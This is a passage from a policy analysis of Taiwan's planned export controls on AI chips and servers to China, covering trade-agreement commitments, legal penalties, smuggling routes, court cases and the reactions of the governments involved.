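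Taiwanese officials would have trouble keeping up with changes like these. The January and November rules both took effect on the day of publication, while Taiwan's last big revision of its control list took almost three months. The ministry could avoid the delay by referring in its notice to "chips in American class 3A090", so that Taiwan's list would change automatically with the American one. But the definition of a crime in Taiwan would then depend on a text that an American agency can change overnight, and Taiwanese courts might well object.

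### What Taiwan promised in the ART

Taiwan and the United States have no formal diplomatic relations, so their unofficial representative offices signed the agreement. According to ABS News Service's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026), it is dated 12 February 2026, and Taiwan's legislature was to review it before it entered into force. Under the text, AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, it takes effect the day after both sides have given notice that they have finished their internal procedures. It is unclear whether both had done so by December 2026. The economy minister has still cited the commitments as a reason for the chip plan, and the ministry can control chips under Taiwan's own law whether or not the agreement is in force.

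Article 5.2 contains the main promises on export controls. Taiwan agreed to:

- align with the American controls in force and ensure that they "are not backfilled or undermined" (backfilling means supplying what another country has refused to sell)
- issue further rules against the diversion of advanced chips and computers to "covered nations", which American law defines as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea
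- align its rules with the American ones, "particularly with respect to the U.S. Foreign Direct Product Rule"
- be able to take "both administrative and criminal enforcement actions" against violations and smuggling
- "initiate necessary legal reforms" so that it can control unlisted goods for security reasons other than weapons of mass destruction, and can control intangible technology, such as a design sent by email
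- consult regularly with Washington on the US Entity List and American sanctions lists, "with a view to restricting transactions" with the firms on them

Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) concludes that the agreement goes further than Taiwan's existing controls. *U.S., Taiwan sign reciprocal trade pact, bolstering bilateral strategic economic ties*, from the Taiwanese law firm TIPLO, says only that Taiwan will "continue to refine" its rules.

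Both descriptions are fair, because the promises are broad but vague. The agreement doesn't mention TPP or give any other threshold. It gives Taiwan six months to accept vehicles that meet American safety standards, but sets no deadline for the export controls. Taiwan has to consult on the Entity List but doesn't have to copy it. It only has to "initiate" legal reforms, which is about as much as a government without a majority in the legislature can promise.

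Aligning with controls "in force" most naturally means following whatever rules Washington has at the time. On that reading, Taiwan agreed to match the January, May and November measures. Taiwanese negotiators could reply that aligning two systems doesn't mean making them identical, and nothing in the text settles the question.

If Washington thinks Taiwan has fallen short, it can act under its own law, after consultations when practicable. Either side can leave the agreement with six months' notice. American officials may also take Taiwan's cooperation into account when they apply their own export controls or consider tariff exceptions, so Taiwan has a reason to do more than the minimum.

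### What Taiwan could copy

The table compares the main parts of the American system with Taiwan's promises and with the ministry's powers under the Foreign Trade Act.

| American rule | What Taiwan has promised or planned | What the ministry could do under the present Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance thresholds for chips and servers | Alignment; a threshold is likely, but there is no figure | Copy them by notice |
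| Licence for all buyers in China, including Hong Kong and Macau | A control on sales to China; nothing said about Hong Kong and Macau | Cover the mainland by notice; it would probably have to name Hong Kong and Macau separately |
| Up to 20 years in prison | Criminal enforcement, with no minimum sentence | Apply the existing five-year maximum; a longer term needs an amendment |
| FDPR | Alignment | Control the same goods when they leave Taiwan, but not goods made abroad |
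| Licence for Chinese-owned firms in other countries | Nothing specific | Require a permit, but generally not make a violation a crime |
| Licence for chips going to data centres that serve Chinese firms | Nothing specific | Refuse permits for servers, but not regulate the renting of computing power |
| US Entity List | Consultation | Add the same firms to Taiwan's own list |
| Controls on intangible technology | To begin legal reforms | Probably little without new law |

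The promise on the FDPR could mean two different things. The more modest is that Taiwan will control exports from the island of the chips and servers that the American rule covers. The ministry could do this by notice, without needing to determine whose technology went into them, because Taiwanese customs already has authority over anything leaving the island.

The ambitious reading is that Taiwan would have its own FDPR. A server assembled in Mexico with TSMC chips would then need a Taiwanese permit before going to China. The present Act doesn't cover such shipments, so this would almost certainly take new legislation. Taiwan would also have to persuade Mexico and other countries to help enforce it. Chuang reported in November that the ministry planned to align with the FDPR, with the stated aim of stopping Taiwan from becoming a transshipment loophole. That aim fits the modest reading better.

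Restricted areas are defined by location, not ownership, so a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia falls outside them. An exporter who sends a controlled server there without a permit commits at most an administrative violation. The ministry could add the company's Malaysian subsidiary to its entity list, but that would usually not change the penalty.

Taiwan could also make Malaysia itself a restricted area for AI servers, which would make unauthorised shipments there a crime. This would roughly match the new American treatment of Malaysia and the other four countries. No Taiwanese official appears to have suggested it, and it would be awkward to impose on a friendly trading partner.

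Taiwan's rule could cover more destinations than the American one. The United States requires licences for AI chips only for certain destinations, buyers and uses, while Taiwan requires permits for goods on its main control list to nearly every destination. If the ministry adds AI servers to that list without exemptions, Taiwanese companies will need permits to ship them to the United States or Germany as well as China. The existing exemption for small sales to the United States and Japan has a value limit far too low to cover a single server.

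The ministry would probably write new exemptions or make a separate list for China, because reviewing every AI server that leaves Taiwan would be an enormous job. But if servers sent to Japan were exempt from permits, officials would have less information about them, and Japan was one of the countries on the smugglers' route in the Keelung case.

### A chip that Washington has approved for China

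Suppose Washington licenses the sale of H200s, which are made in Taiwan, to a Chinese internet company. Would Taiwanese officials have to approve the sale too?

The answer depends on the route the chips take. Under the January policy, they have to go to the United States for testing and ship to China from there, so any Taiwanese permit would be for an export to the United States. If Nvidia sends them there as ordinary stock and finds the Chinese buyer later, Taiwanese officials have no say in that sale.

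The answer is less clear if Nvidia already has a Chinese buyer when the chips leave Taiwan. An accurate export form would name the Chinese company as the end user. Taiwanese officials would then have to decide whether to treat the shipment as an export to the United States or as an indirect export to China. Their announcements about the plan don't cover this case.

Under the planned control, an exporter shipping chips directly from Taiwan to China would need a Taiwanese permit even if Washington granted a licence, which it probably wouldn't. An American licence doesn't count as authorisation under Taiwan's law, so shipping the chips with only that licence would be a crime in Taiwan.

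A direct sale of H20 chips to an unlisted Chinese firm could break American law without breaking Taiwan's if Washington still required a licence for the H20 under the 2025 letter and Taiwan copied only the published thresholds.

The ART doesn't oblige Taiwan to approve every sale Washington approves. Its commitments are about preventing sales, and a Taiwanese refusal would hardly undermine American controls. But a refusal could annoy Washington, which wrote the January policy to allow some of these sales, and Nvidia, whose business matters a great deal to Taiwan.

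Taiwan could avoid most such conflicts by exempting any shipment that has an American licence. Exporters would like that, but it would leave the decision entirely to Washington. Officials are more likely to require a Taiwanese permit and ask for the American licence as part of the application. They already do something similar when a company re-exports controlled goods from a country that requires its own approval. A separate permit would let them approve most licensed sales quickly and still refuse one if Taiwan's intelligence services knew something about the buyer that Washington didn't.

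## Which smuggling routes would the wider control close?

The wider control would make it a crime to ship AI servers straight to any buyer in mainland China without a permit. If the servers went through another country, prosecutors would also have to prove that the exporter knew their final destination. In the Keelung case, most of the servers that reached China went through Indonesia or Japan. As of December 2026, the government has published no draft, and some of the details it has yet to settle would determine whether entire routes are open or closed.

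### One shipment, five buyers

Suppose a dealer in Taipei sells ten servers, each with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and ships them without asking for a permit. Assume this server model isn't on Taiwan's current control list. Assume also that the ministry adds AI servers to its main control list and makes mainland China a restricted area for them, which is the simplest rule that fits what the economy minister has said.

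| Buyer | Present rules | Wider control | What a prosecutor would have to prove | Still unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei | Permit needed; the dealer risks a fine | Permit needed; shipping without one is a crime | The dealer knowingly sent controlled servers to the mainland | Whether officials would ever grant a permit |
| Unlisted cloud company in Shanghai | No permit needed | Same as for Huawei | Same as for Huawei | Any exemptions for ordinary companies |
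| New shell company in Hong Kong | Permit probably needed, because the buyer has no business record; the dealer risks a fine | Permit needed; a crime if the rule covers Hong Kong | If the rule leaves out Hong Kong, that the dealer knew the servers were going on to the mainland | Whether the rule names Hong Kong and Macau |
| Japanese trading firm that secretly resells to China | No permit needed if nothing looks wrong | Permit usually needed; a crime only if the dealer knows about the resale | The dealer knew the servers were going to China | Whether the present exemptions for Japan would apply |
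| Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia | No permit needed unless the buyer is listed | Permit needed; the dealer risks a fine | No crime to prove | Whether AI servers go on the main list or on one only for China |

The dealer would need an American licence for all of these sales except the one to Japan. The Japanese firm would break American law by reselling the servers, and the dealer would too if it knew about the plan.

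The wider control would most affect the sale to the Shanghai company. Investigators would no longer have to prove that the company was buying for Huawei, because a delivery address in Shanghai would usually be enough to prove the destination.

The dealer could still claim not to have known that the servers needed a permit. Judges take this defense seriously, as a case about computers for Iran shows. But once the ministry has published a threshold, the claim would be hard to believe from someone who sells AI servers for a living.

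The wider control would affect the data centre in Malaysia least, since it is outside any restricted area. If the ministry put AI servers on a list that applies only to China, the dealer wouldn't need a permit to ship them there.

### Proving what the exporter knew

The Iran case, against Gigabyte's subsidiary GIGAIPC, is probably the best guide to how courts would treat the Japanese trading firm. According to the Taiwan High Court's January 2025 ruling, a GIGAIPC sales manager tried three times in December 2018 to ship goods including industrial computers to a customer in Isfahan, Iran.

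1. GIGAIPC withdrew the first shipment because the airline would not carry its lithium batteries.
2. On the second try, a customs officer checked the product catalogues and found that goods declared as "indicator panels" were computers, which need a permit for Iran. GIGAIPC withdrew the shipment again.
3. About a week later the company declared the same goods with a Hong Kong logistics firm as the recipient. Customs released them, because Hong Kong was not a restricted area.

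The company's lawyers argued that nobody had proved the computers reached Iran. The judges replied that the Foreign Trade Act punishes sending goods towards a restricted area, whether or not they arrive. They reasoned that customs is the last point at which Taiwan can stop an export, and that this is before the goods arrive anywhere.

The prosecutors therefore needed to prove what the manager knew, and they had the chat messages. The customer's freight agent in Hong Kong wrote that other cargo for Iran was waiting for this delivery. In the same group chat, the manager explained that the goods had to return to GIGAIPC before going to Hong Kong because a direct transfer "will have record in custom". The manager later told friends that the goods had entered Hong Kong on their way to Iran.

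If China became a restricted area for AI servers, the same reasoning would apply to a dealer who ships servers to Tokyo knowing that they are going on to Shenzhen. The ministry could prosecute that dealer without a separate rule on re-exports. It would need such a rule to act against a Japanese firm that had deceived an honest dealer, and Taiwan would have great difficulty enforcing it in Japan.

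Prosecuting false statements about the end user as forgery, which is already possible, partly substitutes for the wider control, but it works only if somebody asked for a statement. Article 13 of the Act also forbids exporters from changing a declared end user without permission. In the Ministry of Economic Affairs' text of the Act, however, the specific penalties for this apply only to goods that were imported into Taiwan.

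GIGAIPC's manager also left unusually good evidence, including a customs form from a week earlier that named the Iranian buyer. More careful smugglers would name the intermediary from the start. Hanham and colleagues describe a 2015 American indictment alleging that a manager at the Taiwanese branch of the trading company Hosoda coached an Iranian customer on how to do this. The orders and payments were to come from a company in a third country, which should wait before forwarding the parts or mix them with other parts. The customer used a company in Turkey. American investigators had the emails, but the invoices alone would have shown an ordinary sale to Turkey.

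Carelessness isn't enough for a conviction under Article 27 of the Foreign Trade Act, because Taiwan's Criminal Code punishes negligence only where a statute provides for it, and Article 27 doesn't. But the code's definition of intent includes foreseeing a result and accepting it, so a dealer who thought the servers would probably end up in China and shipped them anyway could in principle be guilty. In practice, the dealer would claim to have trusted the buyer, and a prosecutor without messages showing otherwise would struggle to disprove it.

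Under the wider control, prosecutors would at least not have to prove a military purpose. Lai Chung-chiang of the Economic Democracy Union complained to the Taipei Times (2026) in March that selling advanced chips to China is a crime only if the seller knowingly intends them for weapons. That is roughly the test for imported goods diverted to a weapons programme, and hardly any commercial sale of AI servers would meet it.

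The GIGAIPC judges also rejected a constitutional challenge that would have threatened the whole plan. The defence argued that the Act leaves too much of the crime for the ministry to define by notice. The judges found the Act clear enough because it states the purpose of the controls and limits them to strategic goods and restricted areas. But they described those goods as weapons, or items connected with making or controlling weapons, and a smuggler's lawyer could argue that a commercial AI server is neither. The same could be said of the industrial panel computers in the GIGAIPC case, so the argument would probably fail.

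The court held that a company is guilty only if it is itself at fault, a defence its employees don't have. GIGAIPC's manager could approve orders alone within a 100-unit limit. That limit may be reasonable for panel computers, but if a company applied it to AI servers, one employee could ship ten of them, worth around US$5 million, without anyone else's approval.

More than six years after the shipment, the court upheld a fine of NT$500,000 (about US$16,000) against GIGAIPC, a third of the maximum at the time. Hanham and colleagues report that the owner of Ho Li Enterprises, who sent computer-controlled lathes to North Korea through China, got six months in prison for falsifying documents but could pay NT$1,000 a day instead, or roughly NT$180,000 in all. The five-year maximum is a poor guide to the sentence a smuggler should expect, though two cases can't establish a pattern and AI servers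 are worth far more than lathes.

### Hong Kong, Macau and goods in transit

The GIGAIPC ruling supports the narrow reading of "mainland area" in the ministry's 2022 notice, because the judges accepted that Hong Kong was not a restricted area. Macau isn't on the list of restricted areas either.

If the ministry added AI servers only to the entry for the mainland, smugglers' obvious choice would be to declare a shell company in Hong Kong as the buyer. Prosecutors would then need the kind of messages they had in the GIGAIPC case. If the ministry also named Hong Kong and Macau, as it would have to do to match the American rule, a delivery address in either would be enough, just as one in Shanghai would be.

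Naming places such as Hong Kong would also affect legitimate trade. Hong Kong was one of the main destinations for Taiwan's controlled goods in 2012, according to Hanham and colleagues. A bank there may have ordinary reasons to buy a powerful server.

Goods that only pass through Taiwan fall under a separate rule, which could matter for the US$2.5 billion Super Micro case in the United States. A researcher at the Economic Democracy Union, citing the indictment, told the Taipei Times that the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to a company in Southeast Asia. If the company in Taiwan imported the servers and sold them on, it exported them, and the ordinary permit rules applied. If the servers only changed ships or waited in a bonded warehouse, they were in transit, and the separate rule applied.

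Under the wider control, the owner of AI servers in transit to China would have to apply for permission first, which isn't necessary now. The Ministry of Economic Affairs' regulations require the application to include an assurance about the end use and an approval from the exporting country's government, which for American servers would mean an American licence.

It is less clear whether an owner who skipped the application could go to prison, because Article 27 covers exports and imports but doesn't mention transit. Officials could still confiscate the goods, and losing ten servers worth US$5 million would cost the owner far more than the maximum fine. But if the shipping papers named a buyer in Thailand, the servers would not officially be bound for a restricted area, and customs officers would need some other reason to open the crate.

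### Attempts, and Taiwanese people abroad

Taiwan's Criminal Code punishes an attempt only if the law that creates the crime says so, and Article 27 doesn't, so an exporter whose servers never get past customs has probably not committed the new crime. In the GIGAIPC case, the trade bureau decided not to penalise even the second shipment, which was openly declared as going to a buyer in Iran, because it was a first violation and a minor one.

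In the Keelung case, customs officers stopped 56 servers on their way to Japan. Even under the wider control, prosecutors would probably have had to charge that part of the scheme as forgery, much as they did. The ministry can't fix this in a notice, but the legislature could with one sentence in an amendment.

Taiwan also mostly couldn't prosecute its citizens for acts committed entirely abroad. Apart from a list of particular offences, the Criminal Code applies to citizens abroad only if the crime carries a minimum sentence of at least three years, and the Foreign Trade Act sets a maximum of five years but no minimum. A Taiwanese trader in Osaka who buys AI servers there and sends them to Shanghai may break Japanese or American law, but not this Act. If the trader planned the deal with a dealer in Taipei who shipped the servers, part of the crime happened in Taiwan, and prosecutors could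 charge both.

Taiwanese investigators would still need evidence from Japan. Hanham and colleagues found that even when investigators knew of wrongdoing abroad, they could not act on it because they were excluded from international bodies.

### Can customs recognise an AI server?

The officer who stopped GIGAIPC's computers had a fairly easy rule to apply. The officer told investigators that any computer or phone going to Iran or North Korea counts as a strategic good, while a mouse or keyboard doesn't. A rule based on computing power is harder to apply because servers that look the same from outside can hold different chips, and an officer has to know which chips are above the threshold.

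Officers also start from what the exporter has written. The GIGAIPC officer described first looking up how customs had previously classified goods of the same name. In the Keelung case, the exporters allegedly gave the servers a false name. Smugglers know that a correct model number would help an officer a great deal.

The Control Yuan's April 2026 summary lists some improvements. In November 2024, customs asked for a better filter in the database of controlled goods, and it got one three months later. The trade agency, customs and the research institute that classifies products have also set up a direct line of contact. If the ministry published a list of chip models along with the threshold, customs officers could search the database for those models.

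Computer systems don't stop customs officials from taking bribes. Hanham and colleagues report that in 2013, twenty customs officials at the port of Kaohsiung took kickbacks to skip inspections or overlook false papers for used machinery from Japan.

Taiwan's checks on buyers are weakest for exports to Japan, where the Keelung group allegedly tried to send its last 56 servers. Under current rules, a company with an officially approved compliance programme needs no individual permit to send controlled goods of any value to an unlisted buyer there. Other exporters can get a two-year permit for Japan that covers several shipments. If the ministry kept these rules, an approved server maker could supply the Japanese trading firm without any official checking who the firm was.

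Approved companies are meant to check their customers themselves, which works if the staff are honest. Super Micro and Nvidia had their own checks in the Keelung case, but prosecutors say insiders helped the buyer pass them.

There does not appear to be a public figure for how many Taiwanese officials review permits or investigate export cases. The Control Yuan's summary instead gives the number of briefings for exporters, 16 in 2023 and 20 in 2024. Taiwan may lack courtroom experience more than it lacks staff. Hanham and colleagues knew of several prosecutors and investigators with special training in 2013, but none of those officials had prosecuted a trade violation by 2016. The Keelung prosecutors, however, have now put together a large case.

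Taiwan joined an American programme on export controls and border security in 2007, as 白, 陳 and colleagues (2024) note in *無形技術移轉暨滴水不漏管制工作坊*, a report on a workshop in Seoul. The programme trains Taiwanese officials to review permits, enforce the law and stop goods at the border. It also paid most of the cost of sending a prosecutor, an intelligence officer and others to the workshop.

There is much less evidence of cooperation with Japan. Two Taiwanese trade officials attended Japan's annual seminar on export controls in February 2024 (李 and 黃, 2024, *出席 113 年「第 30 屆亞洲出口管制研討會」報告*). About 200 people took part, including officials and academics from China, Malaysia and Indonesia. Such a seminar is useful for making contacts, but investigators need someone in Japan who will visit a warehouse and count the servers.

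### Singapore and Malaysia

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the machines. Singapore's law minister said the following week that the servers had come from Dell and Super Micro and gone on to Malaysia, but that the government didn't yet know whether Malaysia was the final destination. Prosecutors valued the deals at US$390 million. The maximum sentence for the fraud charge is 20 years in prison.

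Taiwan did something similar in Keelung, where prosecutors also brought charges over the lie told to the supplier instead of the export. Singapore's much longer maximum sentence suggests that Taiwan could have deterred smugglers more strongly by raising its penalties for deception, without any new export control. But a fraud charge, like a forgery charge, doesn't cover a seller who knows where the servers are going and sells them anyway.

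In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export American AI chips from Malaysia or move them through the country. This covers an intermediary's onward shipment of servers, which Taiwan's rule would miss. If Indonesia had enforced a similar rule, whoever forwarded the 50 servers in the Keelung case would have had to get an Indonesian permit or lie again.

It is hard to tell how well the Malaysian rule works. The Keelung group allegedly used Indonesia and Japan, which might mean that smugglers now avoid Malaysia, or just that the group had contacts in those two countries. If smugglers do switch countries, each new permit rule makes their work slower and more expensive, but the rules stop them only once every country they could use has one.

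Malaysia's rule doesn't cover the Chinese-owned data centre, because its servers never leave Malaysia. The American licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia, in force since November 2026, covers the sale of chips to it much better than anything Taiwan has announced.

### Chips that Chinese companies use from a distance

A Chinese company that rents the ten servers over the internet doesn't need to smuggle them. The servers stay in Malaysia or Japan, and only data crosses the border. Taiwan's entity list doesn't cover this, and nothing the government has said suggests that the wider control would. The export rules are the same whether the tenant is a small company in Shanghai or Huawei.

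American officials now limit rentals of remote access to AI chips, but only above a certain size. Ten servers with eight B300s each have a combined total processing performance of about 4.3 million, roughly a third of the threshold.

If Taiwan put AI servers on the main control list, the dealer would have to tell officials what the data centre in Malaysia was for. Officials could also ask who was going to rent the machines, and refuse the permit if they disliked the answer. But if the tenants changed a month after delivery, the servers would already be in Malaysia, and Taiwan could do very little.

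## Who wants the wider control, and who objects?

American officials, President Lai Ching-te's government and legislators from the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) all want Taiwan to control AI chip sales to China more tightly, for somewhat different reasons. Beijing objects loudly, while Taiwanese industry has said much less, probably because American law already stops most of the sales the plan would cover. As of December 2026, no large Taiwanese company appears to have publicly opposed the plan, and the opposition parties do not appear to have published a position on it.

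### Washington's complaint about Taiwan

American officials were already making this complaint in 2003. According to the Control Yuan's 2025 report, the US defence official Richard Lawless told TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, and others at a conference in San Jose that year that Taiwanese technology companies had to consider Taiwan's own security when they sold to China or built plants there. The US government also sent two officials that year to warn Taiwan's National Security Council that China could use Taiwanese technology in missiles.

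In 2021 the Washington Post reported that a Chinese company had used American technology in a supercomputer for simulating hypersonic missiles. TSMC had made the chips. Newtalk reported that Lai Chung-chiang of the Economic Democracy Union raised the case again in June 2026 and complained that the economy minister at the time had only offered companies training in following the rules.

Some American demands concern Washington's own rules. On 8 June 2026, the day before the press reported Taiwan's plan, a Republican and a Democratic senator asked the Trump administration to tighten its rules on contract chipmakers such as TSMC. According to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026), they wanted to stop these companies from making advanced AI chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms.

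Washington's interim final rule, sometimes called a draft in news reports, went some way towards this when it took effect on 19 November 2026. 陳 reports that Taiwan's economy ministry expects US-approved chip factories and packaging companies to lose a licence exemption they could previously use for some chips if the chip's designer is in China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. This can affect TSMC without any change to Taiwanese law.

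Washington needs Taiwan's help more with finished servers, because a dealer in Taipei may have little to fear from an American court. The Keelung case supports the American complaint here. The economy ministry said on 6 December that several cases of suspected diversion were under judicial investigation and that it was looking into others with American agencies.

But Taiwan is only one of several gaps. A stricter law in Taiwan would not have stopped the servers in the US$2.5 billion Super Micro case from leaving the United States, where they were assembled.

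Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told shareholders that a data centre pieced together from smuggled products was a "dead end" because Nvidia wouldn't support or repair them, according to Newtalk. Chinese buyers have been paying nearly twice the American price for B300 servers, which suggests they disagree. Members of Congress aren't satisfied either, and the House Intelligence Committee was due to question Huang in a classified hearing on 10 December.

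### Security and the trade bargain

When the plan became public in June, the economy ministry said that its controls on strategic goods served national security and kept up with international practice, according to Newtalk. China threatens to take Taiwan by force, so Taiwan has at least as much reason as the United States to worry about what the Chinese military does with AI chips. The Control Yuan argued in 2025 that Taiwan should hold exports to China to a stricter standard because of this threat.

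This argument doesn't explain the timing well. China was threatening Taiwan in 2012, when the ministry removed most of the criminal penalties, and in 2022, when it wrote a special list for Russia but not for China. The proposal to cover every Chinese customer emerged during trade talks with the United States. Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China to align* (2026) reports that President Lai promised in 2025 to address American concerns about export controls, without saying what they were.

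Taiwan has a lot to lose if those talks go badly. 科技新報's *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026) reports that the United States imposed a 10% tariff on Taiwanese goods in July 2026. The Taiwan Institute of Economic Research considered this a favourable result because Taiwan's competitors faced higher rates. The Control Yuan had warned that Washington might retaliate if it thought Taiwan was helping China's technology industry.

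The plan probably came in 2026 because of the bargain, and the government was probably willing to accept it because of security concerns. President Lai's government had already acted against Chinese technology companies, adding Huawei to its Entity List in June 2025. By then, American officials had been telling Taipei for years that Huawei was helping China's military.

The new tariff also exposes a weakness in the bargain. Taiwan promised in February to tighten its export controls, but the American tariff system changed five months later. Washington imposed the new tariff under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 because its earlier tariffs had lost their legal basis.

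### An argument mostly within the ruling party

Chung Chia-pin, the legislator pressing hardest for new controls, belongs to the president's party, the DPP. Chung and Lai Chung-chiang blame governments of both main parties. By their account, the DPP government of Chen Shui-bian put China under the stricter controls in 2002, and the Kuomintang (KMT) government of Ma Ying-jeou loosened them in 2012. The DPP returned to power in 2016, and none of the four trade chiefs since then has reversed the change.

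The record supports most of their claims, including the criticism of their own side. Their explanation for the 2012 decision is less certain. Lai Chung-chiang says the trade chief at the time loosened the rules to advance a services trade agreement with China. Officials said then that Taiwanese companies had asked for the change. Both could be true, since the KMT government was generally trying to expand trade with China.

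Chung compares twelve items for China with more than ten thousand for other restricted areas, which makes Taiwan's controls on exports to China sound looser than they are. The comparison is accurate for the criminal penalty but not for the permit requirement.

The opposition KMT has a record of favouring closer trade with China, but its legislators may prefer arguing about the government's dealings with Washington to opposing the plan. Opposing it would mean defending smugglers' freedom from prosecution, which is an unattractive cause. 公視新聞 reported that the disagreement at the November hearing on the DPP bill was mainly about whether to change the law or just the ministry's notice.

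Neither route would satisfy the Control Yuan's expert, who wanted a separate law partly to keep the economy ministry from deciding economic questions that affect national security. The expert had a point, because the ministry also has to promote exports. In July, according to Sputnik, Economy Minister Kung Ming-hsin cited companies' interests as a reason for caution about wider controls. But another agency would still have to ask the ministry's engineers which chips to control.

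### What would exporters lose?

No public figure appears to exist for how much AI hardware above the American thresholds Taiwan lawfully sells to China. The amount is probably very small, because direct sales from Taiwan already need an American licence that officials refuse by default. Most of the sales a matching Taiwanese rule would stop are therefore already illegal under American law.

Taiwan sells China many other chips, and companies would lose much more if the ministry set a lower threshold than the American one. That is unlikely because the ministry plans to follow the American rules, but even the American thresholds would affect the most powerful gaming cards.

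Shares in Gigabyte and Asustek fell after the June report, so investors evidently expected some harm. They may have been worried about gaming cards, Chinese retaliation, or servers that Chinese customers obtain through other countries. A manufacturer is paid for a server even if someone later smuggles it, so a crackdown on smuggling can reduce honest manufacturers' sales.

Known smuggling is tiny compared with Taiwan's exports. The 74 servers in the Keelung case would have cost roughly US$40 million at American prices, or about 0.02% of the US$192 billion of data-processing machines that Taiwan exported in the first eight months of 2026. Undiscovered smuggling could be many times larger and still be a small part of the trade.

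A ban would bring companies compliance costs as well as lost sales to China. The United Daily News, a major Taiwanese newspaper, quoted industry insiders who said a ban "is bound to increase corporate compliance costs", according to Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026). The insiders were surely right about this, although the Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and was looking for critics of the plan.

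The work for companies would depend on which list the ministry uses. Under a China-only list, a company would need to compare each product with the threshold and apply for a permit only when it had a lawful Chinese order, which would be rare. If the ministry put AI servers on the main list without exemptions, companies would need permits for every foreign customer. An ordinary permit lasts six months, so a server maker with 50 regular customers abroad would need at least 100 permits a year.

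Large companies would find a Taiwanese application easier than small ones would, because they already classify their products and screen customers to comply with American law and could reuse much of that information. A small distributor may have no compliance staff. It is also the kind of company that a smuggler would approach, so some of the extra work would be useful.

The legal risk would change most for individual managers. A manager could face up to five years in prison for a sale to China that Taiwan now punishes with at most a fine on the company. An honest mistake still wouldn't be a crime, but a manager under investigation might have to spend a long time proving that the mistake was honest. Companies would probably make two people approve each sale and refuse buyers they know little about. Some legitimate small customers would then struggle to buy servers.

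Industry opinion on controls was already split before the plan. The Control Yuan's expert said that companies dependent on the Chinese market opposed controls because they feared for their business, while companies that competed with Chinese firms in technology supported them as protection against theft. An AI server maker has reasons to be in either group. It may oppose controls because it sells ordinary electronics in China. But it can also lose customers to a competitor that ignores the American rules, and a Taiwanese criminal law would make ignoring them riskier.

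The ministry says it is talking to companies and will consider their operating needs. Two earlier bills on sensitive technology failed because industry objected, so officials have a good reason to settle the list of products before they publish a draft.

### Beijing's words and actions

After Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its entity list in June 2025, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused the DPP of "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the US" and said this would hurt Taiwan.

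On 9 July 2025, about a month after the Huawei listing, China's commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods to eight Taiwanese companies and institutes, including the aircraft maker AIDC and the government's main weapons developer. The choice of targets suggests that the ban was not retaliation for the listing. All eight did military work, and chipmakers or their suppliers would have been more obvious targets for a direct response. The ministry also accused the eight of helping pro-independence forces, and the ban came on the first day of Taiwan's largest annual military exercise.

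On 17 June 2026, Chen Binhua, a spokesperson for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, said that the wider plan, if the reports were true, would show the DPP "recklessly pushing for economic decoupling" to win American support for independence (Xinhua, *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports*, 2026). Chen also said it would abuse the courts to disrupt supply chains and speed up the loss of Taiwan's industrial advantages. Chen announced no countermeasure and invited Taiwanese companies to invest in the mainland.

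A mainland expert quoted in the Global Times predicted that Taiwan would go from a "high-tech island" to a "hollowed-out island". But if American rules already block nearly all the sales, a matching Taiwanese rule can't do much more damage to the industry. Taiwan is more likely to lose factories because server makers are moving production to places such as Mexico, a shift that has little to do with this plan.

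The Taiwan Affairs Office kept up its criticism after Kung confirmed the plan in October. On 28 October, Sputnik reported, a spokesperson said that people trying to hold back mainland technology companies were the real source of risk in the global chip industry. As of early December 2026, Beijing does not appear to have announced any retaliation specifically for the plan. It may be waiting because Taiwan has not yet issued a rule.

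If Beijing decides to retaliate, it could target Taiwanese investment or exports. Taiwan's government had approved about US$210 billion of investment in China by the end of 2024, according to the Control Yuan, which also complained that Beijing readily finds excuses to ban Taiwanese goods. China stopped buying Taiwanese pineapples in 2021 and grouper in 2022. It would find chips and electronic parts harder to give up, because they make up most of what Taiwan sells to China and Chinese factories need them. Beijing would probably choose farm products again, or put pressure on Taiwanese companies with factories in China.

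TechNews argued on 12 June that the threat of Chinese economic coercion no longer influenced Taipei's decisions on chip controls. That is somewhat overstated, since the government had still not published a draft six months later. But the delay has other explanations, and no Taiwanese official has publicly cited fear of China as a reason for it.

### Two days of chip curbs on South Africa

Taiwan was quicker to back down in a dispute with South Africa in September 2025. South Africa, which has diplomatic relations with Beijing, wanted Taiwan to move its de facto embassy out of the capital, Pretoria. Taiwan responded by curbing chip exports to the country, but reversed the decision two days later.

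Foreign minister Lin Chia-lung said shortly afterwards that Taiwan didn't want to weaponise semiconductors but would need to respond if others harmed its interests. These positions are hard to reconcile. If Taiwan will cut off chips over a diplomatic insult, customers have to consider what else might provoke it. Beijing criticised the curbs, and Taiwan's leaders were uneasy about restricting the industry that had made its stock market the fifth largest in the world.

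Unlike the curbs on South Africa, the China plan is meant to keep particular products from a military rival, and officials aren't demanding anything from China in return. This gives Taiwan a better answer to the charge that it is using chips as a weapon, but only if it applies the rule consistently. If officials began to approve or refuse permits based on how trade talks were going, the rule would look much more like the South African curbs.

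### Should Taiwan follow Washington or judge for itself?

Washington changes its chip rules for reasons that have little to do with Taiwan. In January it made H200 sales to China easier, and in November it issued an interim final rule restricting chip sales to some foreign data centres. A future American president could relax the controls further in return for concessions from Beijing, such as larger purchases of American farm goods. If Taiwan's list followed the American one automatically, Taiwan would relax its controls too, even though the Chinese military threatens Taiwan far more directly than the United States.

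So far this has been more of a risk than a pattern. TechNews noted that the United States did not loosen its controls after Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping and invited him to visit. The Pentagon expanded its list of Chinese military companies to 80 parent companies and 188 entities. But the January change shows that Washington can reverse its policy on a specific chip.

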